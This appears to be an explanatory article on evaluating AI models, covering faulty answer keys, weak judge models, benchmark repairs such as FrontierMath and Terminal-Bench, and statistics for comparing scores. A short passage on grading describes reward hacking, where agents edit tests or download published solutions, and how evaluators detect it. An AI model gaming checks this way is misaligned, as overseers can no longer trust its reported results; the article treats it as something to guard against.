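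Grouping rows by a feature chosen in advance also reduces noise. In *ComponentBench*, every page has a known level of clutter. On uncluttered pages, GPT-5.4 solved 86.1% of the tasks when given only a screenshot and 81.6% when also given a text description of the page's elements. On moderately cluttered pages, it solved 72.6% with the screenshot alone and 82.3% with the description added. Each percentage covers many tasks, so this reversal is much stronger evidence than any single row. It suggests that clutter affects whether the description helps, which the overall averages of 83.8% and 81.5% hide.

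If an evaluator publishes the tasks along with the results, later models may see them in training, and an agent with web access might find the answers during the test. Epoch AI allowed GPT-5 Pro to search the web during its Tier 4 run because the problems were not public. An evaluator can avoid both risks by publishing a table that numbers the tasks but omits their text. Readers can still calculate pass@k, count changes between runs and make paired comparisons, but they can't check whether a task is faulty or see what the difficult tasks have in common.

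Some benchmarks can generate new versions of their tasks. *CogArena* publishes its code, but most of its experiments create a different random sequence of images or questions for each session, so those experiments have no fixed set of answers for a model to memorise.

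## How do grading rules and faulty tasks change scores?

Every cell in a per-task table records a grader's decision, and graders make mistakes. The task itself can also be faulty, for instance when its stored answer is wrong. These errors can change a score substantially. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in April 2026 and 72.5% in June, after Epoch AI had corrected the benchmark. Corrections usually change the scores more than the ranking, although models with similar scores can swap places.

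### Four kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a program that checks the model's final answer against an answer key. It is cheap to run and consistent, and it works best when an answer has only one natural form, such as a whole number. But a model can earn the point with faulty reasoning, or lose it because the task and the key don't match. Epoch AI found an error in the wording of one of FrontierMath's public problems. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

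For software tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests that run on the model's work. The tests may require something the instructions don't mention, or may contradict the instructions. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the instructions for one task in version 2.0 called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect. Tests can also be too loose and accept work that doesn't complete the task.

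A model judge is a language model that compares an answer with the key or a list of criteria. It can recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, but it can also misread one or get the mathematics wrong.

Human experts still mark many proofs, as Balunovic and colleagues' two judges did for the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. This is slow and expensive, but it tests the whole argument, not only the result. A model can do much better on final answers than on proofs. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* rated xAI's model as state of the art on medium-hard school competitions but found much room for improvement on proofs. That comparison involves different problems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the grading method. An evaluator would have to mark the same responses twice to isolate it, once on the final answer alone and once on every step.

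### When the judge is weaker than the model

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and set aside 247 that were unsuitable for grading against a final answer. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181.

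Two judges graded the same answers: Omni-Judge, a small open model that the benchmark's makers trained for the purpose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The last column of the table covers only the hardest quarter of the problems.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference, in points | Difference on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | +6.5 | +12.0 |
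| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −0.1 | −3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | +1.1 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | +5.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | +4.4 | +6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third when Omni-Judge grades the answers and first when GPT-5 mini grades the same answers. The benchmark has more than 4,000 problems, so this change is far too large to be explained by which problems it happened to include.

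Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed to find out which judge was right. In 14 cases the problem or its answer key was faulty, even though the researchers had already cleaned the dataset. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements. Most often it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key gave the same number as 1/2 + √93/6.

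The 96.4% is Omni-Judge's error rate on answers where the two judges disagreed, not its overall error rate. The judges agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers, and the mathematicians didn't check those, so the comparison leaves out any mistakes that both judges made.

GPT-5's scores also show how errors can cancel out. The two judges' scores differ by only about 44 answers, although the judges disagreed on 338. GPT-5 mini must therefore have accepted roughly 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and rejected roughly 150 that Omni-Judge accepted. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5's average would have thought the judges nearly interchangeable. For Gemini 3 Pro, the disagreements were mostly in the same direction.

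Using a stronger judge model doesn't fix errors in the answer key. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 described an infinite family of solutions. The family includes (9, 2), for which mn − 1 = 17 and m² + n² = 85, a multiple of 17. GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's answer wrong because its instructions were to treat the key as correct. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for the wrong reasons.

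### Questions that reward guessing

Ballon and colleagues set aside 247 problems, 5.6% of Omni-MATH. A judge that only compares final answers can't grade them properly.

For 115 problems that ask for a proof, the answer key contains only a short phrase such as "Yes, proven". In one example, GPT-5 answered "True" and supplied a proof, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because the key read "Proven: such a circle S exists". Another 54 problems ask for an estimate and award points for closeness. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the original competition, but Omni-Judge gave it no credit.

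Another 61 problems came with an image in the original competition, but most of those images were missing from the dataset. GPT-5 replied to 28 of these problems that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A guess could have earned a point, so tasks like these favour models that guess over models that admit they can't answer.

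### Repairing FrontierMath

Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in stages. In January 2026 it reported faults in two Tier 4 problems, which needed different remedies.

One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the models' existing answers. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings turned out to have solved the problem. Each correct answer was worth 2.1 points. Since no model was run again, the correction introduced no new random variation.

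The other problem had a mistake in its wording, so the old answers couldn't be used. Epoch reran it for every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it, but GPT-5.2 at xhigh did not. Results can vary by chance between runs, so the higher setting may just have been unlucky. Epoch didn't rerun the problem for models below 10%, although one more success would have raised a model with four solved problems from 8% to 10%.

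A much larger repair followed. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had checked the dataset, the June version addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Earlier human reviews had suggested that only about one problem in 20 needed correction, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the AI consultancy Digital Applied.

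Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. The table shows Tier 4 scores for four systems before and after the correction. Digital Applied gives both scores for GPT-5.5 and for Google's AI co-mathematician, a research system, as well as the new score for GPT-5.5 Pro. The old score for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from SiliconANGLE (2026), and both scores for GPT-5 Pro come from Epoch AI. The numbers of solved problems are calculated from the percentages.

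| System | Old version | Corrected version | Old score × 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% (19 of 48) | 78.0% (32 of 41) | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 57% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 19.5% (8 of 41) | 20% |

The last column is a rough prediction. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems, including the two public ones. If no model could get credit on those 19, and they were otherwise as hard as the rest, the old scores were 31/50 of what they should have been, so the prediction multiplies them by 50/31, or about 1.61.

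The prediction is close for the co-mathematician and GPT-5 Pro but about 15 points too low for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Faulty problems can't explain the whole rise for GPT-5.5 Pro. It solved 13 more problems, but Epoch had corrected only 12 in the tier, so at least one new success came on an unchanged problem. Chance may account for some of the rest, since one standard error on 41 problems is about 7 points. The test conditions may also have differed. The older figure for GPT-5.5 Pro comes from OpenAI's launch comparison, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* says Epoch ran the models in its standard harness for the new results.

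The ranking of these four systems mostly held, but the top two swapped places. The co-mathematician had led GPT-5.5 Pro by four problems and now trails it by one. Its old run also didn't have the compute limits that applied to the other models, so its original lead may not have been fair.

Comparing scores from before and after the problems were corrected makes progress look faster than it was. The Decoder compares Claude Fable 5's 88% on the corrected Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. The older score would probably have been higher on the corrected problems, perhaps as much as 16% by the same calculation. Most of the improvement is therefore real, but part of it comes from the corrections.

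### How a wrong key looks like a hard problem

If a task's answer key is wrong, even the best model fails the task on every attempt, so the task looks beyond current AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined every available run of every model on FrontierMath's three easier tiers. Together, the models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch guessed that the total would stay below 70% even if all the runs were repeated indefinitely.

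In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version of these tiers. Models had improved in the meantime, but the faults had probably also limited earlier scores. Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, which leaves 57% with no known error. Models had also solved 57% of the problems, but the match may be a coincidence, since the models of 2025 can't have solved every sound problem and may have received credit on some faulty ones. Still, many of the problems that no model solved must have been impossible to get right because of their faults.

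A model's perfect score is evidence that the answer keys are correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a Tier 4 score of 98% and described this as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. In Epoch AI's data, Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41 problems. A month later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100%, so it matched the answer key even on the problem Astra missed.

### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a similar share of faulty tasks. Buchanan, Linderman and Re checked its 89 tasks with automated tests and a model judge in *Benchmarks as Software*, and found defects in 28 of them (31%). They published the repairs as version 2.1.

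Nine of the tasks needed software from the internet that had changed since the benchmark's release. Another eight gave too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests, like the one with the two database languages. After the repairs, every task was solved by at least one agent, according to Terminal-Bench.

After 28 of the 89 tasks were repaired, scores rose for all but a few pairs of model and harness. The largest gain was 12.1 points, or about 11 tasks, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. If that whole gain came from the repaired tasks, the agent's success rate on them rose by about 38 points.

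Buchanan and colleagues compared the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repair and report a Spearman correlation of 0.958. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For n agents it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an agent moved. With 19 agents, a value of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so an agent typically moved between one and two places. If agents had only swapped with their immediate neighbours, there could have been at most nine swaps, and the correlation could not have fallen below 0.984. At least one agent must therefore have moved two places or more.

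A correlation this high suggests that the overall order of strong and weak agents is reliable. It is weaker evidence for the order at the top of the table, because two leaders could swap places with almost no effect on the correlation.

The repair also changed the agents' measured token efficiency, raising it for some and lowering it for others. Of the tokens that agents had used in failed attempts at the changed tasks, 28.8% went on work that was confirmed solvable in version 2.1. The choice of harness could matter more than the repair. With the same OpenAI model on version 2.1, switching from OpenAI's Codex harness to the standard Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, and Buchanan and colleagues conclude that Terminus-2 had mainly been running out of time.

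### Why the order can survive

Suppose a share w of a benchmark's tasks has a wrong key, and no model gets credit on those tasks. A model that solves a share p of the sound tasks then scores

observed score = (1 − w) × p

When w is 40%, a model that deserves 90% scores 54%, and one that deserves 70% scores 42%. No model can score above 60%, but the ranking stays the same because every score shrinks by the same factor.

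Errors by a judge have a similar effect. If the judge rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, the expected score is

observed score = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p)

and the gap between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − m − f. If the judge rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a true gap of 10 points becomes 8.5.

Wrong answer keys can still reverse a small gap between models because they shrink the gap but not the random variation. Suppose two models have expected scores of 90% and 85% on 41 problems with correct keys, a difference of about two problems. If 40% of the keys are wrong, their expected scores fall to 54% and 51%, a difference of about one problem. The standard error of the leader's score rises from 4.7 to 7.8 points because scores near 50% vary more than scores near 100%, so the better model is much more likely to finish behind.

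The ranking can also change when a fault affects some models more than others. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.5 points lower when graded by Omni-Judge than by GPT-5 mini, while Kimi K2 Thinking's score barely changed, so Kimi moved ahead. A tight memory limit similarly penalises only the models whose approach needs more memory. An evaluator can look for such effects by checking a sample of rejected answers from each model. If the share of wrongly rejected answers is similar across models, the ranking is probably reliable even though the scores are too low.

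Developers also change their graders and tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* warns that, partly because of such changes, scores in the company's earlier system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, are generally not directly comparable with the newest ones. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for frequent small corrections, after which evaluators would rerun models only on the corrected tasks.

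### Which of several answers counts

When a model may submit more than one answer, the evaluator has to decide which one counts. For example, a model might submit a wrong answer, then the right one, and then another wrong one.

| Answer that counts | Result |
|---|---|
| first | failure |
| best | success |
| last | failure |

Scoring a model on the best of its three answers shows whether any of them was correct. A user without an answer key would have to choose among them, so scoring the first or last answer is usually closer to real use.

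This choice makes a large difference in the UK AI Security Institute's study of inference compute, where McFadyen and colleagues counted the best submission. The table shows how many points this added compared with counting the first, with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
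| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 |

In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Given the 12.7-point gain in the table, that exception can apply only to the last submission. On SWE-Bench Pro, models tended to reach a correct repair and keep it.

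The study's main findings about serial and parallel compute were the same under all three rules. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks. This suggests that users without an answer key can get part of the gain from extra submissions.

Crediting the best answer also makes lucky guesses more likely. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so if an evaluator applied the study's limit of 999 submissions, a model could score about 99.9% by trying the numbers in turn.

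Using a model as the judge adds a similar risk. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, it has a 22% chance of accepting at least one of 12 wrong submissions (1 − 0.98¹²). McFadyen and colleagues graded Humanity's Last Exam with GPT-4o-mini, a much older and weaker model than those they tested. Without feedback, it took 12 submissions to reach 90% of the total gain on that benchmark. Grading errors could therefore account for some of the gain, though the judge had the correct answers to compare with, which makes grading much easier than answering the questions.

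### Refusals, timeouts and missing tasks

An attempt may also end with no answer. The evaluator can count it as a failure, leave it out of the average or run it again. The best choice depends on the cause.

Counting a refusal as a failure makes sense for someone who needs the task done. It is misleading in a test for dangerous abilities, because a model that refuses may still have the ability. Reporting the number of refusals separately makes the results useful for both purposes.

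A server error usually has little to do with the model's ability, so rerunning the attempt is the fairest remedy. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever a single response took longer than 90 minutes. Reruns don't always work, however. When Google's Gemini models caused an unusual number of errors, Epoch AI tried each failed problem at least ten more times and marked it wrong if it still failed. For xAI's Grok 4, it sent problems with network errors straight to the grader, which generally meant they were marked wrong too. The table shows how much marking these problems wrong could have affected scores on the old version of FrontierMath.

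| Model and tier | Problems with errors | Published score | Score without those problems | Score if the model had solved them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 21 of 290 | 10% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 10 of 290 | 38% | 39% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 48 | 19% | 20% | 25% |
| Grok 4, Tier 4 | 8 of 48 | 2% | 3% | 19% |

The last column is an upper limit that no model was likely to reach. Leaving out the missing problems gives a more plausible score, but only if errors occur at random. Errors may be more common when a model reasons for a long time, and models tend to reason longest on hard problems. If so, the remaining problems are easier on average than the full set, and the score is too high.

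DeepSeek-V3.2's host had a very high error rate, so Epoch instead drew a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried each one until it finished. A random sample doesn't favour easy problems, but using 100 problems rather than 290 makes the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

Sometimes an evaluator can't run part of a benchmark, as with the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks missing from OpenAI's results for o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 334 of the other 477 tasks scores 70.0%. It would score 66.8% if the missing tasks counted as failures, and 71.4% if it had solved them all. A lead of one or two points over a model that attempted all 500 tasks could therefore be due to the missing tasks. Comparing both models on the same 477 tasks avoids the problem, but this requires task-by-task results for both.

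On a small benchmark, one missing result can separate two models. In Epoch AI's data for the corrected Tier 4, which has 41 problems, GPT-6 Sol scores 90.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%. Claude Fable 5.1's score corresponds to 36 of 41. No whole number of successes out of 41 gives 90.0%, but 36 of 40 does, so one of GPT-6 Sol's results is apparently missing. Both models solved 36 problems, and GPT-6 Sol's 2.2-point lead comes entirely from its smaller total.

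## How should models be compared so that the result can be trusted?

An evaluator should decide what a comparison is for before running it. The purpose determines how much compute the models get, which harness runs them and how large a lead matters. An evaluator who makes these choices after seeing the results can easily pick conditions that favour one model, even unintentionally. The table lists six steps in order and the main error each prevents.

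| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the decision and the smallest gap that would change it | measuring the wrong thing, or acting on a trivial lead |
| 2. Choose the range of compute | reporting a ranking that holds at only one budget |
| 3. Fix the harness and the grader | crediting a model with an effect of the software or the marking |
| 4. Check the tasks, then choose how many to use and how often to repeat them | mistaking luck for a difference between models |
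| 5. Compare the models task by task | missing a real difference that two separate averages can't confirm |
| 6. Publish the per-task table with all settings | leaving mistakes where nobody else can find them |

### Start with the decision

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, advises evaluators to decide in advance the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one system to another. A company that has built its product around one model may need a 5-point gain to make switching worthwhile, while a company choosing its first model can take the better one.

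A comparison that uses a threshold can also be inconclusive. Suppose the threshold is 5 points and model A leads by 4 tasks out of 100. If the two models' outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 13 points. The evaluator can't tell whether A's lead meets the threshold and should report the comparison as unresolved.

The decision also determines which measure to use. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on the financial administration of construction projects. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 67%, but its rate fell to 38% when it had to succeed repeatedly. The rates of two Qwen models fell by only 14 and 15 points. Ranking by single attempts would therefore put the models in the wrong order for a financial controller, who needs the work to be right every time.

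The cost of a failure matters too. Suppose model A succeeds on 60% of tasks at $4 per attempt, and model B on 50% at $2. If fixing a failure costs F dollars, the expected cost per task is 4 + 0.4F for A and 2 + 0.5F for B. B is cheaper when F is below $20, and A is cheaper when it is above.

### How the decision sets the budget

A buyer needs to know how well each model does at a price they can afford. METR (2026) calls this the score at fixed expenditure. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index at about 40% of the cost per task. For a buyer whose work resembles the tasks in the index, the lower cost is a good reason to choose Astra. It matters much less to someone who wants to know what each model can do at its best.

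A safety evaluation usually concerns what a person could do with the model if they tried hard, so it needs results at high compute budgets. A low score at a small budget could mean that the model is weak or that it ran out of tokens. To tell these apart, AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets". It checks whether a model's reach (how hard a task it can solve) has stopped rising as compute increases. It also tests frontier models at several budgets and reports reach and reliability at each.

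When the largest budgets are too expensive, an evaluator can project the score from cheaper runs, but the uncertainty grows quickly. Suppose a model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 42% with 10 million. Extending a straight line through these scores, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, gives 2 × 42 − 30, or 54%, at 100 million. If each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the standard error of the projection is √(2² × 3² + 3²), or 6.7 points. The 95% interval is 41% to 67%, and even that assumes the line stays straight. AISI is developing methods for such forecasts and treats their accuracy as an open question.

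Brown proposes that developers update their preparedness frameworks, the policies that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs, to account for realistic high-compute use. A framework that requires safeguards once a model can complete a certain cyberattack would have to state the compute budget for the test. A realistic token budget also changes as prices change. If tokens become ten times cheaper, an attacker with $1,000 can buy ten times as many, so a reassuring result from last year may no longer hold.

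### Fix the harness and the grader

The right harness also depends on the question being asked. ARC Prize publishes separately labelled results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter harness is for seeing what a model can do with its developer's own features. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run its own code, and it treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

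*AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that assist with scientific research, labels each leaderboard entry by whether the agent used the standard tools, a custom interface to them, or entirely custom tools. It also calculates costs from recorded usage with a normalised price list, so later price changes don't affect the comparison.

The machine's resource limits are also part of the setup. Trial runs with ample resources, like those for Terminal-Bench 4.0, show how high the limits must be to avoid affecting the results.

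Grading must guard against reward hacking, in which an agent passes the tests without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests or downloading a published solution. On Terminal-Bench, Artificial Analysis has a model review the full record of every passing attempt, and changes the score to zero if the agent cheated. An agent may look up documentation, and it keeps its score if it searches for the answer, doesn't find it, and then works it out itself.

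Benchmarks change after release, so a comparison must also use the same version for every model. Terminal-Bench uses a three-part version number so that evaluators can tell which old results they can keep.

| Part of the number that changes | Typical changes | What evaluators must do |
|---|---|---|
| first (3.0 to 4.0) | tasks, instructions, tools or machine limits | run the models again |
| second (4.0 to 4.1) | corrected tests or an adjusted judge | regrade the saved work |
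| third | documentation or fixed software versions | nothing, since the old scores remain valid |

Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight: two that models always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved technical problems. When version 4.1 corrected the tests, Artificial Analysis regraded the attempts it had saved from 4.0. It kept the old score wherever a change came only from variation between test runs. Regrading costs far less than running the agents again, and it avoids the random variation that new attempts would add.

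Composite indices change even faster. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. Only one of its three original components remains, and it is now graded differently. A score from June is therefore not comparable with one from November, although the index has the same name.

### More tasks or more repeats

The first step is to check the tasks, because faulty ones can distort a comparison no matter how many times the models attempt them. This can be a large job. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

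The evaluator then has to divide the budget between tasks and repeated attempts at each task. The table assumes a budget of 200 attempts per model and solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. It shows the standard error of a model's score as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks. The last column gives the standard error of the gap between two models tested on the same tasks, using Miller's value of 1/9 for the variance of the difference in their solve rates.

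| Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 2 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 25 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.8 |

Eight attempts at each of 25 tasks give about as precise a score as one attempt at each of 60 tasks, so 140 of the 200 attempts are in effect wasted. The reason is clear from Miller's variance formula. With B attempts in total and K attempts per task, there are B/K tasks, and the variance of the score is

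Var(score) = (K × Var(x) + E[σ²]) / B

For a fixed budget of attempts, random variation between attempts at the same task, E[σ²], adds the same amount to the variance of the estimate however the evaluator divides the budget. The contribution from variation between tasks, Var(x), is multiplied by K, the number of attempts per task. Trying as many tasks as possible once each therefore always gives the most precise estimate, provided that enough tasks exist and are free to obtain.

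Good tasks are often expensive, which can make repeats the better purchase. If a new task costs c to write and check, and an attempt costs a, the most precise result for a given total comes from

K = √( (E[σ²] / Var(x)) × (c / a) )

If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average variance between attempts at the same task, E[σ²], is twice the variance in solve rates across tasks, Var(x). If each task costs $500 and each attempt costs $10, the best number of attempts per task is then √(2 × 50) = 10. If each task costs only $20, the best number is √(2 × 2) = 2.

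Repeated attempts are also the right choice when a benchmark has no more tasks to run. On a 50-task benchmark, going from one attempt per task to four lowers the standard error from 7.1 points to 5.0. The gain is even larger if only those particular tasks matter, because repetition then reduces all of the uncertainty. Measuring pass^k or the solve rate on a single task requires repeats by definition.

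They help most when two models are very similar. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that similar models tend to find the same questions hard. In a paired comparison, luck on individual attempts therefore usually causes more error than the choice of tasks. The table shows Wang's figures for two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

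| Method | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|
| separate averages, one attempt per problem | 11 points |
| separate averages, many attempts | 8 |
| paired comparison, one attempt | 8 |
| paired comparison, many attempts | 2 to 4 |

Wang's most extreme case is a pair of models that began training from the same starting point, tested on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from random variation between attempts. Averaging 36 attempts per task would therefore detect a gap a quarter as large as one attempt per task could. With single attempts, the same precision would take about 9,000 tasks. That is half as many attempts in total, but nobody has 9,000 such tasks.

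A few repeats can also show how precise a score is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks, each with five planned runs. If a model's five results always agree within a task, one run per task gives the same score as all five, but the evaluator can't tell from single runs that the results would agree. Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random quarter of them a second time. If few of these pairs disagree, the interval around the score can be narrower.

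In a test on saved results for 880 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the method used 1,100 answers for each of 16 model configurations. Its intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen answers for 15 of the 16, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%. The evaluator must choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results. The interval covers only the average over the planned runs of these 880 tasks, so it doesn't include uncertainty about other tasks.

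Artificial Analysis generally follows the same logic in its current Intelligence Index, repeating small tests and running large ones once. The standard errors in the table assume evenly spread solve rates.

| Test | Tasks | Attempts at each | Standard error with one attempt | Standard error with these attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 40 | 5 | 7.9 points | 5.4 points |
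| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 100 | 5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Even with five attempts per task, the 40 physics problems give a much less precise score than 1,000 questions asked once. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, is an exception to the pattern of allowing more attempts per task on smaller tests. It has 91 tasks, and models attempt each only once.

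### Compare pairs and publish the table

A paired test needs both models' results on every task. Readers who have only the two averages can use a rule of thumb from Wang. When two models have similar scores and made one attempt per task, the standard error of the gap is roughly that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). For two models near 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points is not statistically significant. Wang tested the rule only on tasks with right or wrong answers, and it doesn't account for tasks that come in groups.

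Per-task results also give a much better estimate of the variation between runs. Many evaluators run a benchmark five times and calculate the standard deviation of the five totals. Wang instead recommends measuring the variance between attempts at each task, averaging it over the tasks and dividing by the number of tasks. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the usual variance estimate was about 500 times as variable as this one. Wang also criticises the original Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that account for the variation between runs but not the choice of tasks.

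A useful published table records each attempt's result, token count, cost and reason for stopping, along with the versions of the model, harness and benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) comes close, in that it reports costs beside accuracy and charts which agents solved which tasks. However, its main tables give the accuracy of each agent's best run, which favours agents with more runs.

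### What one attempt at 68 open problems can show

FrontierMath Erdős is a good example of a carefully specified comparison with very few successes. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced it in September as a set of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, selected them for their difficulty and interest. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It gets one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours, in a harness that anyone can download.

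A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

The two solutions prove that Astra can settle important open problems without human help. As Wang notes, nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved a famous open problem. But the two solutions are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other four models. Astra's results differ from another model's on only two problems, both in Astra's favour, so the exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.5. Astra would have needed to solve at least six problems that the other model failed, a lead of 8.8 points, for the difference to be significant.

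The scores are also imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval for Astra runs from 0.8% to 10%, and a model with no solutions could still have a true rate of up to 5%. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) estimates that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average, which is $300 divided by 3%. Given Astra's interval, the figure could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $37,000.

Epoch AI later made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets or a different setup. The table includes the two solutions from the benchmark run.

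| Problem | Solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's two successes in the benchmark run were evidently not luck, since it solved the same problems on every attempt, always for less than $300. Every solution to the other three problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's budget would have excluded them. Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, all of which failed. This puts Astra's average chance of success on those problems below about 1.7% per attempt, although three failures on a single problem are weak evidence about that problem. The extra attempts cost about $200,000, ten times as much as the benchmark run. Running the other four models again on problems 74 and 126 would have been a far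 cheaper way to find out whether Astra is really ahead of them.

The benchmark run also shows how a dollar budget can go wrong. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and removed a solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. Without this correction, the score would have been 4%. They note that the correction is imperfect because Astra's budget tool still showed $140 left when the model had actually spent $300, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

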